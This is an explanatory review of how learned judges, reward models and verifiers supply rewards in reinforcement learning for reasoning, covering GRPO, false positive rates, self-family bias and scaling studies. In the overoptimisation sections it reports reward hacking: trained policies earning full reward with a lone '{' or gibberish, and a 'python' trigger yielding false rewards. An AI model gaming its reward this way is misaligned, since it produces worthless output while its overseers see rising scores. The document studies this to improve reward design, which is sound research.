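# Do Learned Judges Improve with Scale and Unlabelled Data? Reward Models and Verifiers in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning

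## What is a learned judge, and why does training depend on it?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, each attempt earns a number called a reward, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Developers of large language models rely on it to improve reasoning, and its clearest successes came in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check whether an answer is right. No such program exists for a proof in ordinary prose, a medical explanation or a story, so the reward has to come from a learned judge. A learned judge is any model that scores another model's output, whether it was trained to do so or only prompted. How far reinforcement learning can extend beyond mathematics and code depends partly on how good these judges can become.

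### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of training into four steps. First, the policy receives a question and writes several independent answers. Second, a program or a judge gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Third, the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers. Fourth, it adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and answers with below-average rewards become less probable.

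*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version of this procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If the policy writes *G* answers to a question and they earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A single correct answer among 16 would get +3.87, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

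An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needed a second network about as large as the policy to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves much memory. The full objective also subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this training.

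The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gave it 32 questions per training step and sampled 16 answers to each. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training at this stage used questions, an answer key and a reward, but no worked solutions.

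An answer's correctness affects its advantage only through its reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever earns a reward, including wrong answers.

### Rule-based checkers and where they stop

A rule-based checker is a program that decides whether an output is correct without using a learned model. It may compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program against a suite of tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step. These checks take little compute, and a policy has fewer ways to exploit them than to exploit a learned model.

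They still make mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular mathematics checkers. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but on average the checkers recognised only 86% of correct answers, and 78% on a harder dataset. They mostly missed correct answers that were written in a different form. For example, "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer, but a string comparison treats them as different. The checkers missed more correct answers as the model writing them became stronger. Test suites tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

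A learned judge can solve some of these problems. Huang and colleagues ran a rule-based checker first and used a small language model to judge only the answers the checker rejected. The policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

The more serious limit is that a rule needs something to check against, and much valuable work has no answer key. Guo and colleagues kept learned judges out of their reasoning training because they had seen policies exploit such judges in long runs. They had no alternative for general questions. Even there, they used learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that the policy could start exploiting these rewards if trained on them for longer. They describe scaling up the method on tasks without a reliable reward as an "open challenge".

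### Kinds of judge

A learned judge may be called a verifier or a reward model, depending on its job. A verifier checks whether an answer, proof or program is correct. A reward model produces the score used as the training reward, and developers often fit it to preferences between pairs of answers. One model can do both jobs.

The classic reward model outputs a single number. Its builders take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a score *r*(*x*, *y*) for answer *y* to question *x*. They then collect pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, preferred one (*y*_w, the winner) to the other (*y*_l, the loser). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

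$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the judge to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high score therefore ranks an answer above others but doesn't show that it is correct. That suits GRPO, which also compares answers only within a group. Developers can fit the same formula to correctness by pairing a right answer with a wrong one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the result is still a preference model, though some papers have given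 it other names.

A generative judge writes its verdict as text. It may output only "A" or "B", or "correct" or "incorrect", or it may reason at length before deciding. Reasoning lets the judge work through a hard case, but it takes more computation per verdict and may make the judge easier to mislead. Huang and colleagues suggest that an answer that begins by confidently asserting its own correctness can steer the judge's written reasoning towards acceptance, whereas a judge that only classifies has no intermediate text to steer.

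Judges also differ in how much of an answer they score. An outcome reward model learns from one label per answer, which marks the final result as right or wrong. A process reward model learns from a label on every step of the reasoning, typically correct, neutral or incorrect, so it can penalise a correct result that rests on a bad argument. In *DeepSeekMath*'s process version of GRPO, each piece of text receives the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. Step labels take far more work to collect, and a judge that is good at one of these tasks, scoring final answers or finding faulty steps, is not necessarily good at the other. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting the two separately.

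When comparing published figures, it also matters whether the verifier was given a reference answer. A verifier with a reference only has to decide whether the policy's answer means the same thing, while one without must in effect solve the problem itself. The first task is usually much easier, so a high score on it is weak evidence of performance on the second.

### Static accuracy and reward quality

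Static accuracy is how often a judge is right on a fixed test set. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a set from 3,989 university- or competition-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. An open model answered each question, and human experts labelled whether its answer matched the reference, counting equivalents such as "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as a match. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. A specialised verifier given only the extracted final answer was 89% accurate overall.

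Reward quality is how good a policy becomes when it trains against the judge. Measuring it takes a whole training run, followed by an independent assessment of the policy. In mathematics, an answer key can supply that assessment. Elsewhere, researchers often use a gold evaluator, a stronger fixed judge whose judgments are treated as correct. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. They then froze the model and used it both to label the training data for smaller judges and to rate the policies that those judges trained. It agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs, so it is usable but far from perfect. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that a test becomes circular when the final evaluator comes from the same model family as the judge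 that gave the rewards. This warning applies to Raychev and colleagues, who built all their models from one family, Qwen3.

A verifier can improve on a fixed test and still become a worse source of reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier on labelled examples and tested it on answers that the rules had rejected. The share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the policy trained with it peaked at 55.6%, against 57.3% with the untuned version. After about 450 training iterations, the verifier's rewards surged while GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI that served as the gold evaluator, scored the same policy lower and lower. The policy was earning full reward with answers such as a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish. This is overoptimisation, in which further training raises the judge's score but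 lowers true quality. A fixed test set can miss such flaws in a judge because it contains the sort of answers that models ordinarily write, while training pushes the policy towards anything the judge will accept.

### Why hard problems need a stricter judge

A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error, rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. The share of wrong answers a judge accepts is its false positive rate. The balance between the two errors varies widely. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a mathematics benchmark. They also report that a reward model, on a different test, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

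Take a judge between these extremes, one that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. What its approval is worth depends on how often the policy succeeds. For every 1,000 attempts:

| Attempts that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| 5% | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| 1% | 9 | 198 | 4% |

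The judge is the same in every row, but as the problems get harder, wrong answers increasingly outnumber right ones. Recognising more of the correct answers barely helps. At a 5% success rate, a judge that accepted every correct answer would raise the last column only from 19% to 21%. Harder problems therefore need a judge that accepts a smaller share of wrong answers. To get back to 53%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4% at a 5% success rate, and to about 0.8% at a 1% success rate.

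Training can still work when most accepted answers are wrong. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the direction of learning depends on *J*, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. For the judge in the example, *J* is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A correct answer is still more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, so random errors slow learning but do not reverse it. They slow it more on hard problems. In the same analysis, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With the example judge, this gap is 59% of the gap with a perfect judge when 20% of attempts are correct, and 36% when 5% are.

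Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. When wrong answers earn reward because of some feature that the policy can reproduce, the policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which "python" triggered a false reward, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. The false positive rate can also rise when the model being judged is stronger. They cite a verifier working without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

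### Anchor labels, pseudo-labels and drift

A judge learns what counts as correct from labels. Anchor labels are the trusted ones, usually from people, that keep the judge's standard accurate. They are expensive. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect reliable labels to become harder to obtain as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields.

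Pseudo-labels are a cheap substitute for human labels. A model assigns them, and training then treats them as true. Guo and colleagues used them to train the helpfulness judge for DeepSeek-R1. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the two answers in random order. They then averaged the verdicts and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. A policy can also label its own work by treating the answer it gives most often as correct.

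A judge's mistakes can feed back into training. Drift is a growing gap between what a judge rewards and what is correct as the judge trains on its own or the policy's output. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, rewards were based on the policy's majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, even as the reward kept rising. *DeepSeekMath* explored retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with 10% older data mixed in. This keeps the judge's training data close to what the policy now writes, but the new answers also need labels, and wrong labels would continue the drift.

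Developers can scale up the judge, the number of anchor labels, or the amount of unlabelled data that models generate for themselves. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A forecast of AI progress therefore needs an estimate of how quickly verification can improve. If larger judges and self-generated data are enough, the gains in mathematics and code could spread to other fields about as fast as computing power grows. But if every field needs fresh expert labels, progress would be limited by how quickly people can supply them.

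## Do larger models judge correctness more accurately?

The most direct way to improve a judge is to use a larger model, and accuracy on fixed tests usually rises with the number of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger judges reject fewer correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they accept may fall, stay level or even rise. On hard problems, where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, that share matters more.

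Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained an early verifier for school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained judges to write their verdicts as text in *Generative Verifiers* (2024). Much of the recent evidence comes from general-purpose models that researchers prompt, rather than train, to act as judges, which lets them compare many model sizes and families at once.

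### Wrong rejections fall, wrong acceptances may not

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to competition mathematics and multiple-choice science, and then judged such answers. Each judge saw the question and the proposed answer but no reference answer. It reasoned in writing and finished with "correct" or "incorrect".

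Lu and colleagues studied the effect of size in the 21 post-trained models, which developers had taught to follow instructions and reason after their initial training. Within each family, larger judges were more accurate and rejected fewer correct answers. However, the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers a judge accepts, was erratic and often rose with size, for example when DeepSeek models judged answers from other DeepSeek models.

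A judge can therefore become more accurate even as a smaller share of the answers it accepts are correct. Suppose a solver, the model whose answers are being judged, is right 60% of the time. A small judge accepts 70% of the solver's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so 74% of the judge's verdicts are right. A larger judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so 81% of its verdicts are right. But only 78% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 84% for the small judge.

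For this reason Lu and colleagues prefer a measure they call verifier gain. If the solver's accuracy is *a*, and the judge accepts a share *T* of correct answers and a share *F* of wrong ones, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F} - a$$

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so the gain is how much accuracy improves when the solver samples answers until the judge accepts one. In the example, the gain is 24 percentage points with the small judge and 18 with the large one. To test the formula, the researchers ran this procedure on 144 pairings of solver and judge, with up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains tracked the measured ones, and more closely as the number of attempts rose.

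### Why a judge from another family helps

Models gained least from judging their own answers, slightly more from judging those of other models in their family, and most from judging those of other families. Better solvers gained no more from judging their own answers than weaker ones did, and Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, among the strongest solvers in the study, gained almost nothing. Better solvers also had higher false positive rates on their own answers and their family's, but slightly lower rates on other families' answers.

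This self-family bias has at least two plausible causes. One is that similar models make similar mistakes. Lu and colleagues turned solutions into numerical vectors that represent their content, and measured how close each solver's vectors were to each judge's. The closer they were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, even when the two models came from different families. The other is that strong reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem, so a mistake that remains has a good chance of passing another check by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

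Post-training for reasoning strengthened the pattern. It made the Qwen models better solvers and more useful judges of other families, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Some of the pairings counted as cross-family were between closely related models, because the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning.

A judge from another family may not even need to be the stronger model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, asked for no verdict at all. They had a second model read an answer and measured how improbable it found the words. If the answer *y* to question *x* has *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), and the second model gives each one probability *p*, the score is

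$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A high score suggests an error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 73% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Using the solver's own uncertainty as the score gave 59%. The result barely correlated with how much more capable the second model was (0.11), though a test on some 15 pairs of models could miss a moderate relationship. When Qwen-7B read answers from OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family, the figure was 90%. It was also 84% when Qwen-7B read answers from Qwen-0.5B, a much smaller model in its own family, so the two models need not come from different families. But on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, a stronger second model did help.

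Models from different families still share many errors. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check statements about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Both models accepted the same false statement more often than they would have if their errors were independent: 3.3 times as often for stock prices, 2.3 times for basketball and 1.4 times for the lottery. Using a judge from a different family than the solver removes some of the mistakes the two would otherwise share, but far from all.

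### Hard problems and strong solvers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined why a better judge helps in some cases and not in others. They used 15 models as both solvers and judges on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and they measured the problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

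Overall, models that solved more problems also judged better. The relationship changed with difficulty, as these results from mathematics show:

| Average success rate on the problems | Does better solving bring better judging? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Little, after an early rise | Qwen3-32B solves about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both judge at about 70% |
| 40–50% | Yes, almost in a straight line | A model that solves about 50% judges at about 70%; Qwen3-32B solves about 80% and judges at about 75% |
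| 90–100% | Solving ability no longer separates the judges | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B solve nearly everything, but differ by about 10 points as judges |

In knowledge and verbal reasoning, judges that were better at solving problems were not visibly better at judging the hard ones. This is probably because the judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on hard problems, 39% of the wrong rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. This method can do worse than guessing. If a judge always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong answers because they match its own, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 25%.

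Difficulty had a clear effect on wrong rejections but no consistent effect on wrong acceptances, which depended more on which model wrote the answer. In the result from this study mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every solver had produced at least one wrong answer, so the comparison is fair to both solvers. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, made simple arithmetic mistakes or never gave a final answer. Strong solvers made fewer of these visible errors. They might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a false result.

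A stronger judge does not always filter answers much better. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as filters for mathematics answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the hardest problems, on the easiest ones and on answers from strong solvers. In these cases neither judge raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points. Two Qwen3 judges that reasoned at length caught more errors on easier problems, but they too missed more of the errors made by strong solvers.

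### The best way to train a judge changes with its size

Prompted judges may understate how well a model of a given size can judge, because they haven't been trained for the task. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained code verifiers with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each verifier saw a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, and had to pick the only one that passed every test, without running any code. Guessing would succeed about 32% of the time.

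The full training method was GRPO, with three features that cost computation. The verifier reasoned at length, learned from its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones, and practised on fresh attempts instead of a fixed set of examples. The researchers then removed one feature at a time. The table gives the share of correct choices, averaged over four test sets:

| Training method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
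|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Fixed examples instead of fresh attempts | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Right verdicts only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| Short reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

Training on fixed examples instead of fresh attempts lowered the smallest verifier's score by 23 points and the largest's by 7. Fixed examples work best when the model could plausibly have produced the good ones itself, but the 1.5B model chose correctly only about 1% of the time before training. Removing long reasoning lowered the smallest verifier's score by only 9 points but the largest's by 26. Part of that loss came from a tighter length limit on the shorter reasoning. When both styles had the same limit, long reasoning added about 2 points at 1.5B, 1 point at 7B and 8 points at 14B.

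How much accuracy improves with size therefore depends on the training method. Going from 7B to 14B added 15 points with the full method but only 4 for the short-reasoning verifiers, so someone who tested only those verifiers might conclude that increasing size had nearly stopped helping.

Even the best verifier was less accurate when the wrong programs were nearly right. It chose correctly 88% of the time when the wrong programs failed at least half the tests, but only 67% when they passed 70–90% of them. It did much better on programs from stronger models, at 84%. That seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, but the task is different. Every list in *Aletheia* contains a correct program, so the verifier only has to pick the best candidate and never has to reject them all. The scores therefore don't give a false positive rate.

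### What a smooth loss curve leaves out

Developers of language models can often predict how much a larger model will improve by fitting a curve to smaller ones. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, found a similar regularity for a method called POLAR. Before it learns any human preferences, a POLAR reward model learns to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. It sees two answers from model A, *A*₁ and *A*₂, and one from model B, *B*₁. Training lowers the loss

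$$-\log \sigma\big(r(A_1, A_2) - r(A_1, B_1)\big)$$

which is small when the matching pair scores well above the mixed pair. Across five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on unseen data closely followed a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

The loss falls predictably but slowly as models get larger. Doubling the number of parameters lowers it by about 3%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 9%. If this trend continued, halving the loss would require a model about 12 million times as large.

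This loss does not measure correctness. The same language model writes both right and wrong answers, so a judge could perfectly identify which model wrote an answer without knowing whether the answer is correct. POLAR learns what people want from a second stage of training on human rankings. After that stage, test scores were only loosely related to model size. On science and mathematics questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier reward model by 24.9 points at predicting human preferences, and the 7-billion-parameter version beat it by 26.2. The larger version did, however, work better as a reward.

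### Several small judges instead of a large one

Developers can also combine small judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Weaver for doing this. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote many answers to each question, and judges with at most 8 billion parameters chose among them. The chosen answers were right 70.0% of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for the 8B model's most common answer (a majority vote). A majority vote by the larger Llama 3.3 70B was right 71.6% of the time, or 72.2% in another of the paper's tables.

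The 70B majority vote involved no judge, so this comparison does not show that small judges match large ones. Weaver scored 87.6% when the 70B model wrote the answers and it could use judges of up to 72 billion parameters. The 8B result shows that selection can make up for most of a large difference in solving ability. The small system beat the 70B vote on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but fell 7 points short on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge.

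Weaver's gains depend on how it combines the verdicts. Simply averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1% with the 70B solver, less than a majority vote with no judge. Weaver instead gives more weight to more accurate judges, and it estimates their accuracy largely from how often they agree. Suppose a share *p* of answers is correct, and judge *i* accepts a share *T*ᵢ of correct answers and *F*ᵢ of wrong ones. If the judges err independently, then

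$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = p\,T_i T_j + (1-p)\,F_i F_j$$

The left side can be measured without labels, and a small labelled sample gives *p*. Enough judges provide enough such equations to estimate every *T* and *F*. Agreement between independent judges is strong evidence that their verdict is right. If half the answers are correct, and each judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, an answer that one judge accepts is correct 80% of the time, rising to 94% if two accept it.

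Real judges make correlated errors, as the shared mistakes of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash show. Each judge added to Weaver helped less than the one before, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to biases the judges share on hard examples.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the "generation-verification gap" as the percentage of questions for which a solver produces a correct answer but a judge fails to select one. With 100 attempts per question, the 70B solver produced at least one correct answer for 91.9% of questions. Weaver selected a correct answer for 87.7%, a gap of about 4 points, compared with nearly 20 for majority voting.

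More often, the phrase refers to a model's ability to check answers it could not produce. This advantage varies by task. A completed Sudoku is quick to check even if it took a long time to solve. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from judging on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions, where a judge needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Gains were also smaller on matrix multiplication, since the obvious way to check a product is to compute it again.

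Facts can still be easier to recognise than to recall. Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated material, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly, and the larger models remained better at recognising the facts. But when new training data changed a fact without marking the old version as false, smaller and larger models both tended to accept both versions.

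The researchers then tested commercial models on the stock, basketball and lottery facts. OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of these models, but each company's three versions form a clear order, here from smallest to largest:

| Model | Facts recalled | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% |
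| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% |

Recall improved faster than checking as models grew, so the gap between them was narrower in the larger models. Longer reasoning did not make up for smaller size. When GPT 5.4 mini reasoned for longer, it accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but also 57% of false ones, up from 46%.

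Here, unlike in the study by Lu and colleagues, wrong acceptances fell steadily with size, most likely because the errors came from a different source. Davidson and colleagues made false statements by altering true ones, such as by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. A judge that has learned the score can reject the altered version, and larger models have learned more scores. When a wrong answer comes from a model in the judge's own family, the missing knowledge or faulty tendency that produced it may also keep the judge from detecting the error.

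Increasing a judge's size mainly removes errors caused by gaps in its knowledge. It reduces wrong rejections, most clearly on problems that the larger judge can solve and the smaller one cannot. It also reduces wrong acceptances when the mistake came from a source other than the judge and the larger judge has the knowledge to detect it. There is no similar evidence that size alone reduces wrong acceptances of answers that resemble the judge's own reasoning, or of coherent mistakes by strong solvers. Both cases matter for reinforcement learning, because the policy becomes a stronger solver during training and may come from the same model family as its judge.

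## Does a larger judge train a better model?

After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier, it was more accurate on a fixed test but trained a worse policy. Judges also become more accurate as they get larger, but this might not improve the policies they train.

### The first overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first extensive measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people assess every policy would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold evaluator's score, which was not used to train the policy.

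They did this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes *N* answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far the chosen answers had moved from what the starting policy would write, they used the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

For best-of-N the divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4. Reinforcement learning covers much more distance for the same improvement, which makes *d* useful for comparing judges under one method but not for comparing the two methods. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the scores followed two curves:

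$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects how much true quality rises as the policy moves, and β how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, and overoptimisation begins beyond that point. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), with height β times that distance.

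In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every size of judge, while β fell smoothly as judges grew. Because β appears in an exponent, small reductions matter. In an invented example with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger judge therefore allows longer training and a better final policy, but there is still a peak as long as β is above zero.

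Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter judge picked "A sponge" from ten answers, but a sentence about a tornado from 100. The judge's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

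The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to *N* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *N* = 60,000. The exact form of the other curve is less certain. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it also described direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. But a simple quadratic in *d* fitted their results about as well.

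A larger judge did not always train a much better policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. The larger one gave the policy only a modest extra gain, much smaller than best-of-N sampling with the same judges would suggest. With the judge fixed, larger policies gained less from training. Gao and colleagues had seen the same with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the performance of both peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

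### Larger judges for creative writing

Raychev and colleagues applied this design to generative judges of creative writing. They trained judges of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the labels that their 32B gold evaluator gave to pairs of human-written stories. Each judge came in two versions. They trained the answer-only version to imitate the labels by outputting "A" or "B" directly. They trained the reasoning version with GRPO to write an argument before its verdict, and rewarded it when the verdict matched the label.

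The policies had 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the update made the preferred story more probable relative to the other. Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, the gold evaluator compared the policy's stories with others. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

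The table gives the ratings of a 4B policy trained with the larger judges, averaged over the five best points of each run:

| Judge | Gold rating of the 4B policy |
|---|---:|
| 4B, answer-only | 1467 |
| 8B, answer-only | 1513 |
| 14B, answer-only | 1630 |
| 8B, reasoning | 1488 |
| 14B, reasoning | 1437 |

The 14B answer-only judge was the best one tested for this policy, so increasing the judge's size still helped when it was already larger than the policy. Across all sizes, a fitted line gives the policy a gain of 136 Elo points when an answer-only judge doubles in size and 116 when a reasoning judge does. Policies with those leads would win 69% and 66% of comparisons, respectively. Doubling the policy's size added 176 points with answer-only judges and 119 with reasoning judges.

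The fit behind these slopes has six coefficients for only 16 results, and Raychev and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. The gains were also smaller at the top of the range. From 4B to 14B, the result rose by 163 points with answer-only judges, or about 90 per doubling, and from 8B to 14B it fell with reasoning judges. Extrapolating 136 points per doubling to much larger judges would therefore be risky.

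### More accurate judges, worse stories

At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator on the fixed test more often than the answer-only judge did. But when the judges supplied the training reward, the answer-only judge led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. The exception was the smallest policy, where the reasoning judge led by 35 points. The 95% interval for the answer-only judge's lead was entirely above zero in five of the eight comparisons. These intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons, not variation between training runs, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than "seven of eight" suggests.

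A second experiment compared versions of the same 4B reasoning judge, saved at different points in its training. The judge's test accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

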